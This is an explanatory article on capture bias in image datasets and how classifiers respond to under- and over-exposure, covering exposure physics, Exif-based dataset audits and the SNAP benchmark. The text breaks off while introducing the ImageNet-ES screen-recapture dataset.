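# Capture bias in computer-vision datasets and the sensitivity of image classifiers and detectors to exposure and camera settings

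## How camera settings shape a photograph and how vision models are tested on it

Computer vision models learn to name and locate objects from large collections of photographs, and researchers test them on other photographs. These collections cover some capture conditions (the camera settings and lighting used for an image) far better than others. This unevenness is called capture bias. It has to be judged against a stated reference distribution, because a collection that is lopsided for a night-time delivery robot may suit a daytime photo album well.

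A model may recognise a cup in one photograph but miss the same cup, on the same table, in a second photograph taken with different settings. The second photograph may be so dark that nothing in the file separates the cup from the table. Or the cup may be plainly visible, but the model's training data included hardly any dark pictures. The two photographs may even look alike to any person, and the model's answer changes anyway. These failures need different fixes, and telling them apart requires knowing what the settings did to the picture.

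### From the scene to the sensor

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, and a light meter measures it in lux. Direct sunlight reaches 32,000 to 100,000 lux, an overcast day about 1000, office lighting 320 to 500 and twilight around 10. An object such as a cup reflects part of this light. The lens collects some of the reflected light through an opening, the aperture, and focuses it on the sensor for as long as the shutter stays open.

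Exposure is the light that reaches the sensor per unit area. The exposure time t changes it in direct proportion, so twice the time gives twice the light. The aperture changes it through its area. Photographers describe the aperture by the f-number N, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of the opening, so a larger f-number admits less light. For a fixed scene:

exposure ∝ t / N²

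Going from f/8 to f/16 cuts the light to a quarter. *Photography and camera 101*, a chapter of an online textbook hosted at MIT, explains why the f-number is handier than the diameter of the opening. A longer lens takes in a narrower view and so less light, but at the same f-number it also has a proportionally wider opening, and the two effects cancel.

Photographers count these changes in stops. One stop is a doubling or halving of the light, or of the gain the camera applies to it. Shutter times one stop apart include 1/30 s, 1/60 s and 1/125 s. The f-numbers 5.6, 8, 11, 16 and 22 are also one stop apart. Each is about √2 times the last, because the aperture's area halves when its diameter shrinks by a factor of √2. Strong sun at 100,000 lux is a little over 13 stops brighter than twilight at 10 lux.

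The remaining control, ISO, sets how bright the camera renders a given exposure, without adding light. ISO 800 renders the same exposure three stops brighter than ISO 100. Phones typically have a fixed aperture, so they can adjust only shutter time and ISO.

### What each setting costs

Changing any of these settings alters more than brightness. A long exposure blurs anything that moves. If the image of a cyclist crosses the sensor at 500 pixels per second, it smears over four pixels at 1/125 s and half a pixel at 1/1000 s. A shaking hand blurs the whole frame. Image stabilisation can counter the shake, but not the cyclist's motion.

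A wide aperture gives a shallow depth of field, the range of distances that come out acceptably sharp, so the cup may be sharp while the keyboard behind it is blurred. A narrow aperture brings both into focus, but it also blurs the image through diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening. This blur grows in proportion to the f-number and is about four times as wide at f/22 as at f/5.6.

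High ISO has a reputation for noise, the random speckle that shows up most in dark areas. The reputation is only half deserved. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, another chapter of the same textbook, starts from the light itself. Photons arrive at random times, so a pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N from one shot to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio from this source is

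SNR = N / √N = √N

A bright patch with 10,000 photons per pixel fluctuates by 100, or 1% of the signal, while a shadow with 100 photons per pixel fluctuates by 10, or 10% of the signal, and looks much noisier. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester list a brighter scene, a longer exposure and a bigger pixel as ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but not a higher ISO. According to another lecture from the university, amplification also multiplies any noise that has accumulated before it. High-ISO pictures therefore look noisy mostly because photographers use high ISO when there is little light.

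The electronics also add read noise, which does not depend on the signal. With read noise r, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N / √(N + r²). For large N this is still roughly √N. In very deep shadow it approaches N / r, so the ratio falls in proportion to the light rather than to its square root. Raising ISO in the camera has one advantage over brightening the picture afterwards, because it amplifies the signal before part of the read noise is added.

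### From the sensor to the file

The raw values from a sensor rise in proportion to the light. The values in the JPEG file that a model usually receives do not. A processing chip stands between the two, and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) sets out its typical steps:

1. It subtracts the black level, a constant offset in the sensor's readings.
2. It reconstructs full colour at every pixel from a mosaic of single-colour readings (demosaicing).
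3. It scales the colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral (white balance).
4. It squeezes the range of brightness to fit a display (tone mapping and gamma).
5. It rounds the values and compresses them, typically into a JPEG.

The arrangement of these stages differs between camera makers and models, as *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) notes, so two cameras with identical settings can give different colours for the same scene. Some cameras also apply a digital exposure correction at this stage, which multiplies pixel values without changing the amount of light collected. Designers built these stages for human viewers, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017), and vision models receive the resulting images.

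Gamma matters most when reasoning about brightness. In its simplest form, it replaces a pixel value p with A·p^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and γ = 1/2.2, a common value, a surface at 18% of the sensor's maximum is stored at about 46%, or 117 on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit colour channel. Doubling the light raises the stored value to 160, rather than doubling it to 234. Many cameras use more complex tone curves that vary across the picture, so these figures are only a guide.

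The processing pipeline also changes the noise. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces these changes for a Canon EOS 30D at ISO 1250. Demosaicing leaves each colour channel with its own noise curve, white balance rescales those curves, and JPEG compression removes some of the noise. The noise in the final file no longer follows the √N rule.

A sensor can record detail only within a limited range of brightness, called its dynamic range. Once a pixel has filled with charge, more light adds nothing and the highlight becomes pure white. In the shadows, faint differences disappear into the read noise or round down to pure black. Clipping is the loss of detail where pixels reach black or white, and no later adjustment to the file can restore that detail. The MIT textbook puts dynamic range at 10 to 12 stops for a phone and about 14 for a camera with a full-frame (35 mm)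 sensor, while an outdoor scene with both sun and shadow can exceed 20.

In the simple gamma example, the surface at 18% can take about 2.5 more stops of light before it clips to white, and a sheet of white paper beside it can take much less. Five stops less light lowers the surface's pixel value from 117 to about 24, which is very dark but not black, and everything darker has to fit into the roughly two dozen levels below it.

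The camera also writes metadata into the file in a format called Exif, which records the shutter speed, f-number and ISO, and often whether the exposure was automatic or manual. It rarely records how much light was in the room, so Exif data can show how someone set the camera, but can't alone show whether the picture came out too dark.

### How a camera picks its own exposure

Auto exposure usually aims at a target average brightness. In the common method, as Tedla, Yang and Brown describe it in *Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes*, the software averages the raw pixel values, perhaps giving extra weight to a face or another prominent region, and then changes the exposure to move that average towards the target. The target is typically a raw value between 0.18 and 0.23, which gamma turns into roughly half brightness in the file. Raw values are proportional to light, so dividing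 the target by the average gives the required change in exposure. With an average of 0.05 and a target of 0.20, the picture needs four times the light, and an exposure time of 1/125 s becomes about 1/30 s.

Clipped pixels distort this calculation because a clipped pixel doesn't record how bright the scene was at that point. Tedla and colleagues' implementation discards 99% of the pixels above 0.9 and keeps the remaining 1% only so that there are always some pixels to average.

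They concentrate on aperture priority, in which the photographer fixes the aperture and the camera adjusts the shutter time. In shutter priority, the photographer fixes the shutter time and the camera adjusts the aperture. Auto-ISO lets the camera adjust the gain as well. Two cameras can therefore reach the same average brightness with different settings, one with a long exposure and the other with a high ISO.

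Automatic exposure works when a scene has an ordinary mix of light and dark. In other scenes it fails predictably, because a meter that renders every average as mid-grey makes a snowfield too dark and a black cat too light. If the snow reflects 72% of the light and the target corresponds to 18%, the picture comes out two stops too dark. Photographers correct this by hand with exposure compensation, which shifts the target up or down. When a scene's contrast exceeds the sensor's dynamic range, the software can preserve detail in only part of the scene. Abrupt changes of light, such as a lamp switching on, also cause problems. The automatic setting is a convenient reference point for experiments, but it reflects a convention about what looks normal that doesn't suit every scene.

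### Exposure value and EV offset

With three settings to track, a single number for the combination is useful. The exposure value, EV, is

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

with t in seconds. Take f/8, 1/125 s and ISO 100. N² / t is 64 × 125 = 8000, whose base-2 logarithm is about 13, and the ISO term is zero. Now take f/8, 1/1000 s and ISO 800. N² / t is 64,000, the logarithm is about 16, and the ISO term takes off 3, which again gives about 13. In the same light the two pictures come out equally bright.

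The second exposure lasted an eighth as long, so the sensor received an eighth of the photons, and the photon signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A patch that collects 8000 photons per pixel in the first picture, for a ratio of about 89, collects 1000 in the second, for a ratio of about 32. The second picture is noisier, but the cyclist is sharp only in that one.

A higher EV means a faster shutter, a narrower aperture or a lower ISO, so in the same light it gives a darker image. Exposure compensation uses the opposite sign, and a setting of "+1 EV" makes the picture one stop brighter by moving the camera to settings with a lower EV.

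The formula also leaves out the light in the scene. The same EV 10 settings may make a photograph too bright at noon and too dark at dusk. An experiment that varies the lighting therefore needs a relative measure. The EV offset is how many stops brighter (+) or darker (−) an image is than the camera's automatic setting would make it in the same light. For *SNAP*, a benchmark of tabletop objects photographed under controlled lamps, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) assigned an offset of zero to the EV closest to the automatic setting at each of their two light levels: EV 11 at 1000 lux and EV 5 at 10 lux. The offset is this reference EV minus the EV of the settings used.

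For f/8, 1/60 s and ISO 400, N² / t is 3840. Its base-2 logarithm is about 12, and the ISO term subtracts 2, so the EV is about 10. These settings overexpose by one stop at 1000 lux and underexpose by five stops at 10 lux. The table gives the same calculation for a few other combinations, rounded to whole stops.

| Settings | EV | EV offset at 1000 lux | EV offset at 10 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| f/8, 1/1000 s, ISO 800 | 13 | −2 | −8 |
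| f/8, 1/125 s, ISO 100 | 13 | −2 | −8 |
| f/8, 1/30 s, ISO 100 | 11 | 0 | −6 |
| f/8, 1/60 s, ISO 400 | 10 | +1 | −5 |
| f/8, 2 s, ISO 100 | 5 | +6 | 0 |

The light levels differ by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 stops, but the references differ by only 6 stops. An image at offset 0 in the dim light is therefore probably a little darker than its counterpart in the bright light. Rounding to whole stops could account for most of this 0.6-stop gap.

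Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe settings with equal EV as delivering the same amount of light to the sensor, but this is true only if the ISO is also equal. Their ISO values range from 100 to 6400, or six stops. Two of their pictures with the same light level and EV offset can therefore be equally bright but differ 64-fold in the light collected and eightfold in photon signal-to-noise ratio.

### The models, their scores and the test images

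An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of pictures for which the highest-scoring label is correct. It is a coarse measure because a prediction counts as wrong whether the model ranks the correct label a close second or last.

An object detector also has to locate objects. It returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and a box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box that a human annotator drew. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects it finds) as the confidence threshold varies. Because AP combines labelling and placement errors in one figure, Kotseruba and Tsotsos prefer localisation-recall-precision (LRP), an error measure for which lower is better.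 LRP reports poor placement, false alarms and missed objects separately.

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. It can name objects, as a classifier does, or count them, but scoring its answers takes more care because a correct answer may appear inside a paragraph of unrequested text.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between training and test images, whatever its cause. Lighting is a standard example. Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021) observe in *HDR4CV* that benchmark datasets often contain little variation in illumination, and that methods that do well on them have failed in difficult real-world lighting, especially in scenes with high dynamic range. An image with a window clipped to pure white, for example, differs from ordinary training images and has also lost information.

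To show the same object under different camera settings, most researchers have altered finished pictures in software. ImageNet-C, for example, is a version of the ImageNet collection with artificial blur, noise and brightness changes. This method is easy and leaves the content of the picture fixed, but it only approximates a camera. One stop less light halves the exposure, but under a simple gamma curve it multiplies the values in the file by about 0.73, so halving those values makes the picture too dark. Even with the right factor, darkening a clean photograph leaves out the extra photon noise of a dim exposure, and darkening an overexposed one cannot recover its clipped highlights.

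Another method is recapture, which means photographing existing images on a screen or in print. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by showing 2000 ImageNet pictures on a television and photographing each with 64 combinations of camera settings, with and without external lighting. Recaptured images contain real sensor noise and clipping, and they keep the original labels. However, the camera is photographing a flat, glowing screen, and the picture on it is one that another camera has already exposed and processed. Photographing real objects avoids these problems but is slow. Kotseruba and Tsotsos took 40 to 60 minutes to go through the settings once for a single scene and light level.

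## Capture bias in image datasets

Image datasets end up biased even though the researchers who build them usually aim for variety. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) names four likely causes. Selection bias comes from the choice of scenes, such as mostly city streets in one dataset and mostly landscapes in another. Capture bias comes from the way people photograph their subjects. They tend to centre the object, for example, and almost every mug that Torralba and Efros found through Google's image search had its handle on the right. Label bias comes from vague categories, since one annotator may write "grass" where another writes "lawn". Negative set bias comes from the images used as examples of everything outside a category. If these include no lakes without boats, a boat classifier may learn to recognise water and label it a boat.

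These examples of capture bias concern framing and viewpoint. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) also included the device and the lighting, which brings in shutter speed, aperture and ISO. In their statistical account, capture bias mainly changes p(x), how often each kind of image x occurs, while label bias and negative set bias change p(y | x), the probability of label y for a given image. A dim photograph of a cup may be rare in one collection and common in another, but the correct label is "cup" in both.

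In practice, the types of bias are harder to separate. If nearly all the candles in a dataset are photographed in dark rooms, darkness predicts the label "candle". Selection bias and capture bias can also be hard to tell apart. A dataset may have few night pictures because its builders used search terms that return daytime scenes, or because the photographers stayed indoors after dark.

### Telling datasets apart

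Torralba and Efros demonstrated dataset bias with a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1000 pictures from each of 12 datasets and tested whether it could identify which dataset an unseen picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. To reduce the influence of the scene, they repeated the test on cropped cars from five datasets, and the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Tommasi and colleagues ran the 12-way test on a different mix of datasets and found that features from a neural network separated them much better than older hand-designed features did.

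None of this evidence isolates the effect of camera settings. The cropped cars still differed in pose and type, with many side views in Caltech-101 and many racing cars in ImageNet. Tommasi and colleagues found laboratory sets the easiest to recognise, but these have obvious backgrounds. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite more recent papers by Liu and He (2025) and by Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) for biases in object classes, sizes, backgrounds and viewpoints, and say that few researchers have looked at sensor settings.

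The game also cannot detect a bias that all the collections share, because it detects only differences between them. If they all consist of sharp, well-lit pictures, the good lighting does not help tell them apart. Testing a model on a collection other than its own has the same weakness. In Torralba and Efros's experiment, the average precision of car classifiers fell from 53.4% on their own collection to 27.5% on the others, but any bias that the collections share contributed nothing to that fall. Torralba and Efros suspected that capture bias might be similar across datasets, and detecting such a shared bias requires a reference from outside them.

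### Biased relative to what?

A bias-free picture of the visual world makes little sense, as Torralba and Efros point out, until someone specifies an observer and a task. A simple way to write the comparison is a ratio. If q(c) is the share of a dataset taken under capture condition c, and r(c) is the share in the reference, then

representation of c = q(c) / r(c)

A ratio of 1 means that the condition is as common in the dataset as in the reference, and a ratio below 1 means that it is underrepresented. The same dataset can score differently against different references. If 12% of its pictures come from dim scenes, the ratio is 1.2 against a family album with 10% dim scenes, 0.36 against a design that gives equal weight to dim, medium and bright light, and 0.15 against a night-time robot that meets dim scenes 80% of the time.

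Pictures that people have printed can serve as a sample of the photographs they take. Wueller and Fageth (2018), in *Statistic analysis of millions of digital photos 2017*, examined about 11 million pictures that customers had sent to CEWE, a large European photo printer. The most common exposure time was 1/60 s and the most common ISO was 100. The sample is limited to pictures that Europeans chose to print, and only 30% came from phones, whereas von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, put the phone's share of all photographs today above 90%. Flash use fell from 44% of pictures in Wueller and Fageth's 2008 study to 19% in the later one, because people had begun to photograph without flash in light as low as 5 lux. Whether a dataset's flash use looks biased therefore depends on which survey it is compared with.

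Benchmarks such as SNAP give equal weight to all capture conditions. SNAP varies shutter speed, aperture and ISO in one-stop steps. This helps show where a model fails, because it tests every setting, but the resulting mix of settings is very unlike that of ordinary photography. The full grid includes 30 s at f/5.6 and ISO 6400, which would overexpose by about 17 stops in SNAP's brighter light, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos had to discard frames that were more than 95% black or white. Test sets of this kind also deliberately include settings beyond those of ordinary pictures. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) gives an ISO range of 50 to 3200 for FlickrExif, a set of Flickr photographs, and 200 to 12,800 for the validation images of ImageNet-ES.

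For anyone deploying a model, the reference that matters is the conditions of use, but published figures for these are the hardest to find. A warehouse camera, a phone app and a car each have their own mix of light levels and limits on shutter time. Public audits of datasets therefore compare with the first two references, often without saying which.

### The audit of COCO and VOC2007

COCO (Common Objects in Context) and VOC2007 are standard datasets for training and testing object detectors, and the images in both come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, requested each image's Exif data from Flickr and obtained it for 59% of COCO's training images, 58% of its validation images and 31% of VOC2007. Camera settings were distributed similarly in the two datasets. Most images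 had an ISO of 100, 200, 400 or 800 and an exposure time below 0.1 s, with a spike around 1/60 s, much as in the CEWE prints.

Nearly 90% of the COCO images fell into the chart's row for the shortest exposures, at ISO values up to 800. This concentration is partly due to how the chart divides exposure time. It splits the range from 0 to 1 s into eight equal intervals, so the first runs up to 1/8 s and includes both 1/4000 s and 1/15 s, which are about eight stops apart. The other seven intervals together span three stops. One-stop intervals would spread the same images over many more rows, though long exposures would still be rare.

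Tsotsos and colleagues then estimated the light in each scene from the exposure value. The formula in their paper contains a misprint, a plus sign where there should be a division:

printed: 2^EV = N²/t + ISO/100
standard: 2^EV = (N²/t) / (ISO/100)

The difference is large for indoor photographs. At f/4, 1/60 s and ISO 1600, N²/t is 960 and the ISO term is 16. The standard formula gives an EV of about 6 and the printed one about 10, so the plus sign nearly removes the effect of ISO. Kotseruba and Tsotsos print the standard formula in their later audit, which suggests that the plus sign is a typesetting error. If the error reached the calculation, it moved high-ISO pictures into brighter groups and made the low-light share too small.

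Of the COCO training images with Exif data, 42,045 (61%) were taken in high light (EV 11 and above), 18,456 (27%) in medium light (EV 8 to 10) and 8,054 (12%) in low light (EV −4 to 7). The validation images split in almost the same proportions.

Tsotsos and colleagues used the audit to argue that comparisons on datasets such as COCO and VOC2007 favoured neural networks over older algorithms that pick out distinctive points in an image. In earlier experiments, the older algorithms had worked well only within certain ranges of shutter time and gain. They found hardly any overlap between those ranges and the settings common in the two datasets, whereas the neural networks had trained on the same kind of picture. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the earlier experiments used laboratory cameras with a voltage gain, and they had to substitute ISO for it in the audit. But it shows why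 capture bias matters for ranking methods as well as for training them.

### The audit of 13 datasets

Six years later, Kotseruba and Tsotsos extended the count to 13 datasets, including the huge collections of captioned web images behind many current models. The lists add up to 1.3 billion images. Many of the links had died, and they obtained 980 million. All three tags of interest (shutter speed, f-number and ISO) were present for 44.7 million, which is 3.3% of the images listed and 4.6% of those obtained. Coverage varies enormously by source:

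| Dataset | Main source | Images listed | With all three tags | Share of listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | web image search | 1.6 million | 59,700 | 3.8% |
| COCO | Flickr | 164,000 | 68,600 | 41.8% |
| YFCC15M | Flickr | 15.4 million | 9.5 million | 61.6% |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 26.5 million | 12.1 million | 45.7% |
| LAION-400M | web crawl | 413.6 million | 5.8 million | 1.4% |
| COYO | web crawl | 747 million | 15.3 million | 2.1% |

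The later count's figure of 41.8% for COCO is well below the 59% in the earlier audit and may understate the coverage. It comes from dividing 68,600 tagged images by the 164,000 images in the whole collection. But 68,600 is close to the 68,555 training images that Tsotsos and colleagues had sorted by light level, so the later count may have left out tagged images from the rest of COCO.

The most common settings across the datasets are apertures of f/2.8, f/4, f/5.6 and f/8; ISO 100, 200 and 400; and shutter times of 1/125, 1/60 and 1/30 s. Many other settings appear less often. Cameras set the exposure automatically for 72% of the photographs with Exif data, and photographers set it by hand for 26%. The automatic category includes aperture priority, shutter priority, presets such as "Portrait" and "Landscape", and automatic bracketing, in which the camera deliberately takes some frames too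 dark or too bright.

Pooled percentages like these describe some sources much better than others. WIT and YFCC15M make up about 3% of the images listed but 48% of the images with all three tags, so people who post on Flickr and Wikipedia strongly influence any total. Those people probably use manual exposure more than most. In the first entries of the metadata published with *LAION-Mobile*, a collection of phone pictures from the web, every photograph with a recorded exposure mode used automatic exposure.

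### Old photographs and new phones

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found that most ImageNet images were taken before 2009 and that most COCO images are more than a decade old. As a result, ImageNet's phone category consists largely of flip phones and models with keyboards, while pictures that look like a modern phone are in the "iPod" category. Many models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet scored below 30% on the phones in SNAP, often labelling them "iPod", and even one of the strongest reached only 53%. Models trained on captioned web images, without fine-tuning on ImageNet, recognised the phones.

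This is age bias, and changing the shutter speed would not correct it, because the objects themselves have changed. A researcher who photographs modern phones at many exposures and reports a low average score has measured age bias and sensitivity to exposure together. Age bias and capture bias are also somewhat correlated, since older photographs were taken with older sensors and, if the CEWE prints are representative, more often with flash.

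Newer collections have the same problem. Von Stryk and Keuper assembled 935,399 phone photographs from re-LAION-5B, a 2024 re-release of a large web collection, to test detectors of AI-generated images. The most common model is the iPhone 6. Among the photographs whose phone model they could date, only 212 (0.03%) came from phones released in 2021 or later. These phones merge several exposures and reduce noise with learned software, so a dataset without them lacks that style of processing.

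*Places in the Wild* (2026), a new collection of raw photographs for vision research, shows the familiar pattern of camera settings. Photographers used the camera's fully automatic mode for 99.3% of the pictures, 73% have an ISO between 100 and 400, and 90% have a shutter time shorter than 1/60 s. Its makers describe this as a strong bias towards well-lit outdoor scenes. It is a strong bias relative to a uniform grid of settings, although people mostly photograph places in daylight.

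### From Exif tags to light and exposure

Both audits infer from the recorded camera settings that most of the pictures are well exposed and come from well-lit places. This may well be true, but each step of the inference needs an assumption, and some of the assumptions are weak.

Exif data can represent a whole dataset only if the photographs that have it resemble those that don't. *Privacy Risk Assessment on Online Photos* found that some categories of website were more likely than others to shrink photographs and remove their metadata. *EXIF as Language* (2023) mentions privacy as a common reason why test datasets lack Exif tags. In a web crawl, the images without Exif data also include many that aren't photographs, such as logos and drawings. Some images with camera tags aren't photographs either, because editing software can write the tags into a file. Von Stryk and Keuper started with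 1,035,208 images that carried a phone maker's name and removed 99,809 of them, nearly 10%, as likely screenshots, illustrations, documents and other non-photographs.

Missing Exif data leaves the share of low-light images in COCO's training set uncertain. Exif data covers 59% of the training images, and 12% of those are in the low-light group, which is 7% of the whole set. The true share would be 7% if none of the other 41% were taken in low light, and 48% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone can't exclude anything in between. For the 13 datasets pooled, with 3.3% coverage, the same calculation puts the share of automatic exposures between 2% and 99%.

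The next assumption, that automatic exposure produces a well-exposed subject, does not always hold. A cup in front of a bright window can be several stops too dark even when the camera meters as designed. COCO images often contain many small objects, some in sun and some in shade, but each image has only one set of Exif tags. A photographer may also have set exposure compensation or brightened the file afterwards. Many entries in the *LAION-Mobile* metadata list Photoshop, Instagram or another editor alongside the original shutter speed, which is then no longer a reliable guide to the brightness of the finished picture. Manual exposure is not necessarily bad exposure either, since many photographers who set the camera by hand follow its meter.

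Then there is the light itself. Exif data has no lux reading, so Tsotsos and colleagues borrowed a conversion from Wueller and Fageth, who assume a correctly exposed scene that reflects 18% of the light:

illuminance in lux ≈ 2.5 × 2^EV

SNAP allows a rough check of the conversion, because Kotseruba and Tsotsos measured the light. Their two reference settings were EV 11 at 1000 lux and EV 5 at 10 lux. The conversion gives 5120 lux and 80 lux, which are too high by factors of about five and eight. A tabletop brighter than 18% grey would explain part of the gap, and the position of the light meter could explain more. Still, a scene measured at 1000 lux belongs in the medium group, but its EV would put it in the high group.

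The assumption of correct exposure causes more error than the calibration. Suppose someone photographs a table at 10 lux with settings of EV 11. The picture is six stops underexposed and nearly black, but the method classifies it as high light. In general, a picture underexposed by d stops appears to come from a scene 2^d times brighter than the real one. An audit based on this assumption therefore cannot detect underexposed pictures, whose scarcity is in question.

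Flash is a smaller complication. Its light counts towards the EV, so a photo of a dark room lit by flash can be grouped with photos of bright scenes. This grouping may be appropriate for a vision model, since the subject does look well lit, but it makes the groups a poor guide to how often people took pictures in dark places.

### What the audits establish

These objections weaken the finding that settings are concentrated the least. VOC2007, COCO and the CEWE prints have Exif data for 31%, 59% and 74% of their images, respectively, and all three show similar peaks. Missing metadata could create this pattern by itself only if it distorted all three in much the same way. In COCO, the high and medium groups make up 88% of the 59% with Exif data, so at least 52% of all its training images have settings of EV 8 or above, provided that the tags and the calculation are right.

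The bias is large relative to a uniform grid, but it may be slight relative to the photographs people take, as the similarity to the CEWE prints suggests. Capture conditions are mostly unknown for ImageNet and the web crawls, which matter most for training current models.

The low-light group makes up 12% of COCO, or 8054 pictures, which is enough for a model to learn something from. But cameras compensate for dim light with longer exposures and higher ISO, so most of these pictures are probably of normal brightness, with more noise or blur. A dataset can therefore contain many dimly lit scenes but hardly any dark images, and a model trained on it may do well on a properly exposed photo of an evening street but badly on a photo of the same street four stops darker.

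Some of the missing information could be recovered. Von Stryk and Keuper found a brightness value, the camera's own estimate of scene brightness, in 91% of their starting pool of phone images, and an exposure compensation tag in 82%. Comparing these with the settings could reveal some exposures that the camera or the photographer had deliberately shifted. Measuring exposure in the finished picture requires no metadata, because anyone with the files can count pixels near black and white or, as *Places in the Wild* did, estimate the noise in each image. These measurements would also cover the 97% of listed images that Kotseruba and Tsotsos had to leave out, wherever the links still work.

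## Image classifiers on under- and over-exposed photographs

If training datasets contain few dark or washed-out pictures, classifiers should do worst on such pictures. Testing this requires photographs of the same objects at many exposures, with as little else changed as possible. Kotseruba and Tsotsos built SNAP for this purpose.

### The SNAP photographs

The photographs show ten kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and COCO and fit on a table: backpacks, ties, water bottles, cups, laptops, computer mice, remote controls, keyboards, mobile phones and comic books. Each kind has ten scenes, for 100 in total. A scene contains two to five different objects of one kind, in ordinary poses and with little overlap, on a grey non-reflective cloth. Nothing in it moves, so a 30-second exposure from a tripod comes out sharp. This keeps motion blur from confounding the comparison, but it also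 means that the results don't measure the effect of blur.

The table stood in a blacked-out room between two LED panels, which gave either 1000 or 10 lux. One Canon EOS Rebel T7 took every picture at a focal length of 35 mm and saved it as a JPEG of 1920 × 1280 pixels. For each scene and light level, the camera took one picture on its automatic setting, then went through every combination of 18 shutter times (1/4000 s to 30 s), seven ISO values (100 to 6400) and five f-numbers (5.6 to 22), all in one-stop steps. That is 630 combinations per scene and light level, or 126,000 in all. After discarding the nearly all-black and all-white frames, Kotseruba and Tsotsos kept 37,558 images, about 30% of that total.

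Discarding frames affects the results at the most extreme exposures. A frame taken eight stops too bright stays in the dataset only if at least 5% of its pixels are not pure white. Under the simple gamma curve, a surface stays below white at +8 only if its pixel value at normal exposure is below about 20 on the 0–255 scale, so a scene of black keyboards might be kept where a scene of white cups would be discarded. The brightest frames therefore probably show a different mix of objects from the normally exposed ones, so the difference in accuracy between them does not measure the effect of exposure alone.

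### How 23 classifiers did

Kotseruba and Tsotsos ran 23 classifiers with their default settings on these images. Only two had an average accuracy across all of SNAP that matched their accuracy on ImageNet. Both were versions of CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures with their captions. The others fell short by 10 to 50%.

Exposure accounts for much of the shortfall. Accuracy peaked at EV offsets between −2 and +2, and eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy in this range. Every model was less accurate outside it, and underexposure reduced accuracy more than overexposure did.

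The gamma curve may be one reason for this asymmetry. If a cup has a pixel value of 60 and the cloth behind it has a value of 117, the difference is 57. Two stops more light raises the values to 113 and 220, a difference of 107, while two stops less lowers them to 32 and 62, a difference of 30. Extra light therefore makes a dark object's outline stand out more in the file until the brighter surface clips, whereas underexposure shrinks differences in pixel value across the image. The discarding rule may also contribute, if the objects that stay visible in very bright frames are easier to recognise.

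Large models trained on many images did best. Every model that averaged above 80% had at least 200 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and had trained on at least 400 million images. The type of network mattered less. A vision transformer and VGG-16, a much older convolutional network, performed similarly after ordinary training on ImageNet.

Large models and large training sets did not guarantee high accuracy, however. Two of the classifiers were SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, and both had trained on WebLI, a private collection of billions of captioned images. One scored 81% on SNAP, but the other, with about 400 million parameters, scored 60%. Models trained on hundreds of millions of images also usually learned from captions, and their training data include newer photographs than ImageNet's, so the SNAP results do not show that scale alone explains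 the advantage.

CLIP ConvNeXt-XXL stayed above 70% accuracy even on nearly black images at −5 and nearly white ones at +8. Its developers trained it on two billion images from the LAION web crawl and altered them only by random cropping and erasing, so artificial brightness changes in that stage of training cannot explain its tolerance. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute this tolerance to the greater variety of exposures in LAION, but their evidence for that variety is weak because so few of LAION's images carry Exif data.

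Another possible explanation is the size of the training set, which can include many examples of even a rare condition. If only 1% of two billion pictures were badly exposed, the model would still have trained on 20 million such pictures, more than ten times the number of images in ImageNet.

### What an average over the grid measures

A model's average over SNAP depends heavily on how many extreme exposures the dataset contains. Let a(e) be a classifier's accuracy at offset e, and w(e) the share of pictures at that offset in some use. The accuracy to expect in that use is

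accuracy = Σ w(e) · a(e)

Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores 90% on photographs with exposure offsets between −2 and +2 and 50% on all others. A test that weights the 14 offsets from −5 to +8 equally would give it an average of 64%, because only five of them are in the good range. The same classifier would score 88% on a photo album with 95% of its pictures in that range, and 74% on pictures from a night-time camera with 60% in that range. A report that it "loses 26 points on exposure" would therefore be true only of the evenly weighted test.

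SNAP doesn't weight the exposure offsets exactly equally, because some offsets result from more combinations of settings than others and because some frames were discarded. The curve of accuracy against offset is more useful than the average, since readers who know the exposures in their own application can weight the offsets to match.

The comparison with ImageNet accuracy is also approximate. ImageNet has 1000 categories and many cluttered pictures, while SNAP has ten categories in tidy scenes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos accepted "mug" for a cup and "notebook" for a laptop because ImageNet labels these objects inconsistently. The phones lower accuracy on SNAP, however, because those in ImageNet are so old. If phones make up a tenth of the images, a model that scores 50 points lower on them than on everything else loses five points from its average at any exposure.

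### Photographs of a screen

Ten categories is a small number, and adding more real objects takes a long time. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, covered 200 categories by photographing pictures on a screen. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, is based on 2000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with ten from each category. The screen stood in a dark room where the only other light came from two ceiling lamps.

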